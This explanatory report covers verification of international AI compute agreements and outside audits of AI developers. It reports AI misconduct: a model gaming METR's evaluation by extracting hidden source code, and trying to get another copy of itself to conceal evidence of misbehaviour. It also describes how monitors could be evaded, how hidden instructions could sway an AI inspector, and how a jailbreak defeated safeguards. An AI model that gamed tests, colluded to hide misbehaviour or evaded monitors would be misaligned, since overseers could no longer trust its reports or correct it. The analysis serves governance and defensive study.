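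Dean and Larsen say that their basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. This estimate for a proposed system assumes that the log covers all the company's computing, including any it uses through other companies, and that the auditor can catch jobs in the wrong category. Dean and Larsen also want false reports to carry legal penalties. They would first include the reports in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them into financial disclosures or a stronger regulation.

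*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post, argues that totals like these are not enough to catch covert AI development and that verifiers need evidence about individual jobs. The 6% estimate supports this concern. If it means 6% of all computing, a company with 100,000 H100s could have 4.3 million unexplained chip-hours a month, enough for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about seven weeks. An auditor could still confirm that the company had cut capability research from 66% to 20%, because that change is much larger than the margin of error.

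## How could rivals check each other without exposing their secrets?

Rival states could have a machine read each other's secrets and report only a short answer in a form they agreed on beforehand, such as whether a data centre ran only approved models. Researchers have designed several systems to do this and built some of the parts, but nobody has assembled a complete one.

A regulator can demand a company's records and fine it for lying, but one state can't do this to another. Suppose the United States and China agree to run only models on a shared list, and China wants to check an American data centre. The Chinese don't trust American chips, software or records, and they assume the US government would help its companies cheat. The Americans suspect that the inspectors are spies and that any device the inspectors install is meant to steal model weights. The same fears apply in reverse when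 the United States wants to check a Chinese data centre.

### Transparency against security

A state that wants to show a rival it is keeping an agreement usually has to reveal something the rival could use against it. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements. The tradeoff is especially severe for AI because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas looking at a missile doesn't give an inspector the missile. Looking only at the servers reveals very little, because they look the same whatever they are computing.

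Better verification can lead states to accept agreements they would otherwise refuse. Harack and colleagues give the example of new methods for checking missiles near the end of the Cold War, which helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles possible.

The verifier may also need less transparency than it first seems, because a state that cheats on a treaty usually wants to avoid being found out. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a draft design by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), borrows a rule from cryptography. Cheating doesn't pay if

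p × L > G

where p is the probability of detection, L is what the cheater loses if caught, and G is what it expects to gain. If getting caught would cost ten times as much as cheating would bring, a detection probability just above 10% is enough. A violation that takes 100 hidden jobs, each with an independent 1% chance of exposure, has a 63% chance of coming to light.

This deterrent is weaker if the cheater can blame every discovery on a technical fault. A mismatch in the records could come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that changed one bit of memory. The two sides therefore need to agree in advance how to investigate mismatches, or false alarms could destroy the treaty.

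### Devices that answer yes or no

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for about three decades. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, because the other side could otherwise dismantle a dummy and keep the weapon. A radiation detector could confirm this, but the full reading would also reveal details of the warhead's design. So researchers built information barriers, devices that analyse the reading internally and show the inspector only whether the object passed.

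Cankaya describes two of them. CIVET analyses the detector's data with jointly developed software, running on hardware simple enough for both sides to inspect. TRIS uses custom hardware that performs one operation on a compressed version of the radiation reading.

A similar device for AI could read a data centre's records and report only whether the work was allowed. Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but twenty well-chosen questions are enough to pick out one possibility among a million. The treaty therefore has to limit which questions the verifier can ask and how many.

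Checking AI also requires a more flexible device than checking warheads does. The test for a warhead can stay the same for decades, while the list of approved models and banned uses will change often. A device that can run new tests has to be programmable, which gives each side more ways to tamper with it.

### Trusting a device the other side could have rigged

The verifier worries that the device will approve everything, and the inspected country worries that the device will secretly record what it reads. Publishing the design and building the device together would help with both worries, as long as each side can confirm that the finished device matches the design.

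They can also choose devices at random. Suppose the Americans build 20 identical devices. The Chinese pick ten to take apart and then pick one of the other ten to use. If the Americans have rigged one device, the Chinese have a 50% chance of taking it apart and only a 5% chance of using it. Rigging more devices wouldn't help, because the Chinese would be more likely to find one. The Americans can also take apart a random sample to check for hidden recorders.

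This works only if taking a device apart reveals the tampering. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any parts or changing the layout. Even an electron microscope could hardly detect the change. He concludes that rival states shouldn't count on having a chip they both trust, since nuclear researchers never achieved this for anything beyond extremely simple chips.

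In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about devices that both sides have examined. They say that matching a scan of a chip to its published design is an open research problem.

Cankaya instead proposes that each side use its own computer. Both computers receive the same data, and no answer leaves the room unless their answers match. The two sides then need to share only parts with no electronics to rig, such as an optical splitter. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together so that light sent into one comes out of both.

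### Three designs

Baker and colleagues reviewed the field, interviewed 18 experts and proposed six layers of verification. They focused on activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record traces of their own work for confidential analysis | One side may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
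| Network taps | Devices intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar sensors estimate how much work the chips did, and secure computers rerun samples | Unsolved technical problems, and probably separate secure computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
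| Interviews with staff | Interviewers look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | More adversarial, and harder for third parties to verify |

Baker and colleagues think that a complete version of any layer could verify compliance on its own, and that several would cover each other's weaknesses. If all six were independent and each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, they would all miss it less than 2% of the time. But they are not completely independent. For example, taps and sensors both need secure computers to analyse the evidence, so tampering with those computers could defeat both.

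Harack and colleagues deliberately make the problem harder by assuming that a developer can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that treaties may have to cover AI used by armies and intelligence agencies. One of their schemes combines single-purpose monitoring hardware in each data centre with a separate data centre that both sides have verified. The separate site would analyse evidence without revealing the data.

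Cankaya's design places the analysis computers inside the data centre under inspection, so secret data never leaves, even in encrypted form. But both sides have to guard an analysis room at every site. A single shared site would be easier to guard, but secrets would have to travel there. His design also works with existing AI chips, because it monitors the traffic around them. He wants it to add less than 10% to the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%.

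### From declaration to verdict

In Cankaya's design, the check on the American data centre would work as follows:

1. The Americans group a few hundred chips into a pod that can communicate with the outside world only through a monitored cable. A Chinese tap on the cable hashes all the traffic without trying to interpret it.
2. The tap sends the hashes out through an optical fibre. A splitter gives the Americans a copy, and they check that the tap has sent nothing but correct hashes.
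3. An American device converts the signal from light to electricity and back before passing it on. This removes any message hidden in the light, and sending the hashes in batches removes any message hidden in their timing. Another splitter lets the tap check that the American device hasn't changed the hashes.
4. The Americans keep the original traffic and write a declaration saying what each part of it was, such as an answer to a customer.
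5. The Chinese later pick some hashes at random and send their choice through a one-way link to an isolated room in the data centre.
6. The Americans supply the matching traffic, the declaration and the details needed to repeat the work. The room contains three groups of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party.
7. Each group checks the traffic against the hashes, reruns the model and decides whether the work broke the rules.
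8. The groups compare verdicts. If they agree, a short answer leaves the room through the same kind of filtered link as in steps 2 and 3.

If the work was allowed, the answer could repeat the hashes the Chinese had picked. If not, it could list the hashes of the suspicious traffic.

If the Americans can't produce traffic that matches a hash, they fail the check. The check can also end without a verdict. If the rerun gives a different result, the declaration may be false or there may have been a technical problem, so the two sides investigate. They also investigate if the three groups disagree, and in that case nothing leaves the room. A rigged Chinese computer could still leak a bit of information each time by disagreeing on purpose, so the treaty has to limit how many faults either side can cause.

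The reruns have to match exactly, because any tolerance for rounding differences would leave room for hidden messages. In Cankaya's method, the data centre records everything that affects the rounding, so that other hardware can imitate the original calculation. He has demonstrated this on a model with about 4 billion parameters.

The chips China trusts most may be too simple to run a large model quickly. They could pass the work to powerful chips that China doesn't trust, without including the result the Americans declared. A rigged chip then wouldn't have the declared result to copy. The trusted chips would only have to compare the two results.

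A tap can't detect signals that bypass the cable, such as radio waves or fluctuations on a power line, so the design includes sensors, shielding and jamming. Cankaya thinks these could keep hidden communication below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. That rate could still carry about 30 tokens of text a second, enough for a secret conversation but far less than a few hundred chips can produce. The analysis room needs much stricter protection because it contains a rival's computers and the data centre's secrets, and even a few leaked bits could matter.

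### An inspector that both sides can erase

Rerunning a model can show that it produced a certain output, but deciding whether that output helped with a banned use takes judgement. A human inspector could read the output, but would remember any secrets in it. An AI inspector could read it inside the isolated room, give one of a few permitted answers, and then have its memory wiped.

The two sides could confirm the wipe with a memory challenge, which fills the memory with random data. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a whole pod and hours for solid-state drives.

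In a system called Agentic Witnessing, a language model reads private files and can answer only "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so 1,000 answers could reveal no more than 250 bytes. This is far too little to copy a rival's model, but it could be enough to reveal a valuable trick if the questions were about how that model works. The system also relies on trusted execution environments, so both sides would have to trust the chip maker.

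Another prototype, by Hausenloy and Li, gave an AI inspector readings such as a chip's power use, memory use and temperature. The inspector judged whether the chip was training or running a model, and estimated the model's size. This is easier than judging why someone wanted an answer.

An AI inspector can be manipulated or make mistakes. The country under inspection could hide instructions in the files to influence the verdict, and whoever built the inspector could have given it a backdoor. If each side used its own model, the two might reach different verdicts on borderline cases even without tampering, and every disagreement would start an investigation. If both sides used the same model with the same settings, they would get the same answer, but they would also miss the same things. The inspector therefore seems more useful for picking out cases to investigate than for deciding whether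 a state has broken a treaty.

### Should verification start with inference only?

Researchers disagree about whether to start by verifying only inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, defines this as establishing that monitored chips only run permitted models. Inference-only verification could support a pause on all training. Verifying training is probably harder, but it would let some training continue within agreed limits.

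The best-known plan that starts with inference comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Lui, the plan's supplement on verification recommends inference-only checks first and verified training later. *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the United States and China would first locate an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips, then move them to licensed data centres where each side could send auditors.

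The technical case for monitoring inference before training is strong. During inference, a tap can record a pod's traffic fairly easily because the traffic is mostly text. To monitor training, the verifier would have to enclose the whole cluster or tap its much busier internal networks, and Cankaya considers both more difficult.

A pause would also make some temporary measures useful. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that nobody has time to load a newly trained model. It also suggests rerunning outputs to keep hidden messages below 0.01% of capacity. A cheater could then smuggle at most 50 megabytes a day out of a data centre that sends out 500 gigabytes of text. This limit matters for reinforcement learning, because a cheater could generate the answers it needs in a monitored data centre and smuggle them out to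 train the model somewhere else.

According to the proposal's estimates, any one of its measures would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible, and developers would need at least a year to find a way around them unless AI greatly sped up the research. Governments could use that year to build something more permanent. But memory can't be wiped every few minutes if a full wipe takes tens of minutes, as Cankaya estimates. The wipes would have to become much faster or cover only part of the memory.

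Lui warns against betting nearly all the technical and political effort on inference-only verification, though she doesn't call it useless or want to rush into verifying training. The political risk is that governments won't agree to a pause, which would leave a tool for enforcing one with little use. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the two countries probably have to coordinate.

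Lifland's proposed first step, regular disclosures of how companies use their computing, doesn't require a pause. Inference-only checks would miss a company that used a permitted model to do AI research without training anything. To catch that, the verifier would need to examine what the model wrote, which the AI inspector would do.

Verifying inference first makes sense if governments want a pause soon. But research on verifying training should continue, because a treaty that could never allow training again would be hard to keep in force.

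### How ready is any of this?

Engineers have demonstrated many of the parts separately. The table is based on Cankaya's survey of existing work and open problems.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial devices, including 60 that monitor traffic at Deutsche Börse's Frankfurt exchange | A version tested against attacks by a hostile state |
| Filters for hidden messages in traffic | A research prototype on a programmable switch | A simpler version built into fixed circuits |
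| Exact reruns | A demonstration on one small model | Efficient software for large models |
| Memory checks | Early wiping experiments | A demonstration that response times over a network can show which server holds the data |
| Isolated analysis room | Nuclear devices that give yes-or-no answers | A secure way to install, power and operate the rivals' computers |
| AI inspectors | Small demonstrations | Reliable resistance to deliberate deception |
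| Shielding | Specialised rooms and power filters | Versions that factories can produce in large numbers |

Estimates vary on when a working system could be ready. *Introducing Plan A* estimates one to two years for the technology to monitor licensed data centres. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules about data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification of AI weapons. Baker and colleagues give no date in their summary, but warn that states could probably get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until research makes substantial progress. These estimates are uncertain because nobody has tested a complete system against a determined opponent.

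The field is also small. About 40 people attended a workshop on verifying AI treaties, which Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* calls the first of its kind.

Chinese and Western researchers have started to work on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. "Develop AI responsibly" is too vague, but "train no model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations" could work. The paper groups the methods for checking into three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Some methods are more mature than others, and finding arrangements that both countries can accept will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and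 industry. The paper also recommends considering how to do the research itself in a way that both sides trust.

A May 2026 meeting in Beijing between Presidents Trump and Xi produced a plan for a dialogue on AI safety. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that disputes over access, verification and security could disrupt it, and notes that China announced the dialogue formally while Washington had issued no matching statement. In July, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

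The two countries could sign a treaty before the technology is ready, but it would be much more disruptive. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says a pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could also start with little preparation. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off without learning any of its secrets, but they would need the new technology before they could let it run again.

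## What do outside audits of AI developers actually verify?

Outside audits mostly verify what a model can do when someone queries it and whether a developer's written safety argument supports its conclusion. Evaluators usually take the developer's word that it released the model they tested, that its safeguards work as described, and that it withheld nothing important.

People without special access can check even less. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury) examined 61 public claims by 12 AI developers and found that readers could directly verify only 21% from the information released with the claims.

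### Three evaluations from 2026

Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI gave early access to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In its system card, OpenAI reports that each received a "representative launch checkpoint" and a version that refused fewer requests about hacking. In one of UK AISI's tests, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

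UK AISI also tested the safeguards, and its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a technique that got harmful answers to every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but UK AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked all the confirmed serious jailbreaks from separate campaigns by outside testers. UK AISI therefore verified that an earlier set of safeguards failed, but the evidence that the released set worked came from OpenAI.

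In June, OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without guardrails, the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and written replies to a questionnaire. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

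METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. So even the evaluation of the model's abilities depended partly on the developer's own results.

METR has also reviewed a developer's argument instead of its model. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It wrote that none of them believed the model met its threshold, roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic disclosed that five had at first answered differently, and it had followed up with them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never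 directly answered the question, so Anthropic's claim about all 16 was inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

A more serious weakness of the survey was that its lowest risk option, "Unlikely", covered anything below 50%. All 16 employees could have chosen it while thinking the chance was 40%. METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months of public use.

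Because Anthropic had shared private documents and answered questions, this review caught a false statement that the public could not have caught. But METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with the five employees.

### What the evaluators took on trust

An evaluator who reaches a model through the developer's interface can't tell from its answers whether customers will later get the same model. OpenAI decided which version of GPT-5.5 was "representative". An evaluator could also end up with the wrong version by accident, as the configuration problem suggests.

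Evaluators often ask developers to turn safeguards off. UK AISI did this in a 2026 exercise that compared seven models over 122 runs, because it wanted to know what the models could do without safeguards. Such a test can't show whether the safeguards work for customers. Before relying on an audit result, a customer such as a hospital needs to know whether the safeguards were on during the test.

Selective disclosure is harder to rule out. OpenAI told METR about incidents during its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the incidents. METR would be more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Checking this would require deep access to the company's internal systems,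 which evaluators don't get when they test a model before release.

In a March review of a different Anthropic report, METR (2026) noted minor incidents of misbehaviour that the company's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there were others nobody had found. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low.

Developers can also influence what the public hears. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR had accepted the same terms for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR understood the approval as a check for confidential information and says its conclusions didn't change. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report, though it removed nothing. Readers who see only published reports can't tell whether a developer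 has used such a power. METR warns that its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol isn't "robust formal oversight" that the public can rely on.

METR accepts no payment for this work, but it needs access to the models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, and developers took part in 12 of them. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. When a model's weights are secret, an evaluator who upsets the developer may not be given access again.

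### How much access is enough?

Stephen Casper and colleagues made an influential early case for giving auditors deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor with black-box access can only send queries and read the answers. An auditor with the weights could search for harmful inputs more efficiently, study how the model produces its answers, and train it a little further to see whether dangerous abilities emerge. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see the developer's documents, code, data and internal test results, because even full access to a model doesn't reveal how the developer built and tested it.

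Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, distinguish four levels of access to the model itself:

- **Black-box:** the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs.
- **Grey-box:** she also sees some internal information, such as activations or the probabilities of different words.
- **De facto white-box:** she can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights.
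- **White-box:** she has full access.

The third level is the most promising compromise because an auditor could do nearly everything she could with a copy of the model, while the developer kept the weights. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer auditors to work at the developer's offices but think this is unfeasible for now. For remote audits, they recommend combining secure enclaves with other privacy technology and legal agreements. They point out that the EU's Digital Services Act already gives auditors of very large online platforms access to source code.

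Deeper access doesn't guarantee better findings, as the mixed results of *AuditBench* showed. Documents and interviews may matter more for claims about the company, such as whether it followed its own rules before a release.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues propose that outside experts use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify developers' safety and security claims and assess their practices against relevant standards. They acknowledge that such audits don't yet exist. Most current evaluators get only the access that ordinary users have, and assessments are usually one-off, voluntary and subject to confidential contracts.

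One proposal is for auditors to examine the whole company, not only its flagship product, to avoid abstraction errors. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a harmless chatbot gains access to other software. A company may also protect its public service well but its model weights poorly.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how strong a claim an audit can support. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

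| Level | Time and cost | Main evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; some documents and company statements | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internal access; samples of logs and training data; computing records; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
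| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware attestation; several independent audit teams; unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

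The auditor in the hospital example did an AAL-1 audit: she spent three weeks querying a model and reading documents that the company chose. The hospital mainly wants to know whether it is getting the model she audited. Auditors can first answer that at AAL-2, where they compare statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models, much as a customer might compare new answers with saved ones.

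Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and cite an earlier METR review of an Anthropic report as one of the first examples. They thought AAL-2 would be possible by mid-2026. The three evaluations above don't reach AAL-2, because the evaluators relied on the developer to supply the right model and did not examine the company's practices broadly. METR now proposes working with developers on questions that need more access, such as whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm unnoticed.

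The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Many of its contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and so stand to gain from demand for them. But the proposal also acknowledges that auditing has failed elsewhere. Enron's auditors depended on a few large clients for most of their income, and the public still tends to believe that a financial audit rules out fraud, which auditors don't promise. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit.

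### Can better proofs make accountability worse?

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that verification technology can undermine the accountability it is supposed to support. To build a cryptographic or statistical check, researchers first have to turn a complicated governance problem into something a computer can test. Paris and colleagues contend that existing approaches share unexamined assumptions about how to do this, which lead to systematic fallacies. Dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes, and the public ends up trusting a process that doesn't deserve it. The paper calls for the field to become more interdisciplinary and to develop non-technical checks as well as technical ones.

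Suppose the company sends the hospital each answer with a valid proof that it came from the audited model. The company has received 40 reports from other hospitals that this model miscalculates doses for children, and has told nobody. The hospital's software displays a green tick beside each answer, so its doctors start checking doses less carefully, which makes patients less safe even though the proofs are valid. An auditor would have to read the company's incident reports or talk to its staff to discover the dosing errors.

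People who build such tools could reply that the green tick is at fault. A proof of identity isn't meant to show that a dose is right, and the hospital's software should make that clear. The proof would also help after an accident, because the company couldn't deny that its model had recommended the dose. Without the proof, the company could blame a different version, and nobody could be sure that the 40 reports concerned the model the hospital was using.

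Some loopholes also have technical fixes, such as Luck and colleagues' rule that a company must commit to its model before the auditor draws the questions. According to an article in Lawfare, confidential computing, the technology behind secure enclaves, is "probably enough to get us started with verification", and the approach OpenMined tried with Anthropic and UK AISI could be used at scale today. The claim about scale seems optimistic given how small the trial was.

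Both sides have a point, because a proof can mislead a hospital that treats it as a safety certificate but can also help a hospital establish which model gave an answer. The danger Paris and colleagues describe is greatest when a company chooses which claim to prove. It will pick one it can prove, and a regulator with limited time may not ask about anything else. Regulators can reduce this danger by deciding which claims matter before they consider which are easy to prove.

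### What the law requires

Laws in the EU and the leading US states require developers to disclose a lot, but mostly leave outside verification to voluntary commitments.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers must evaluate models with systemic risk, but the Act lets them do this themselves. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a suitable evaluator.

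Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches that include giving the Commission misleading information.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new leading model, to report how far outside evaluators helped assess its catastrophic risks. A company can comply by reporting that it used none. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take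 effect on 1 January 2027. It likewise relies on disclosure and penalties and doesn't require an outside audit.

These state laws would do little to protect the hospital. SB 53 defines a catastrophe, roughly, as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A company that lied about which model was calculating doses would probably face more legal risk under contract and consumer-protection law. According to Brundage and colleagues, the two state laws also leave out social harms such as emotional dependence on AI, which the EU code partly covers.

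### Penalties, whistleblowers and inspections

Fines, like treaty penalties, deter cheating only if the expected loss exceeds the gain. If the chance of being caught is 10%, a $1 million penalty costs a dishonest company $100,000 on average, which is trivial for a large AI developer. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the EU's maximum fine is €300 million, or €30 million on average at the same odds. Reputational damage could add much more in either case.

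Employees can raise the odds of detection because they know things that no outside test can reveal. Suppose 50 people know that the company has switched the hospital's model, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one reports it is 64%, but only 10% if just five people know. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. EU whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Brundage and colleagues also propose rewards for people who reveal unreported computing.

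Inspectors who arrive with little warning can look for machines missing from the company's records and question staff before they can coordinate their answers. No AI developer currently faces the regular unannounced inspections that AAL-4 calls for. Until then, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors follow a rule from financial auditing by drawing an adverse conclusion when a company withholds something without a good reason. As with unravelling, this works only if the auditor knows that the missing record exists, and she may first hear of it from an employee.
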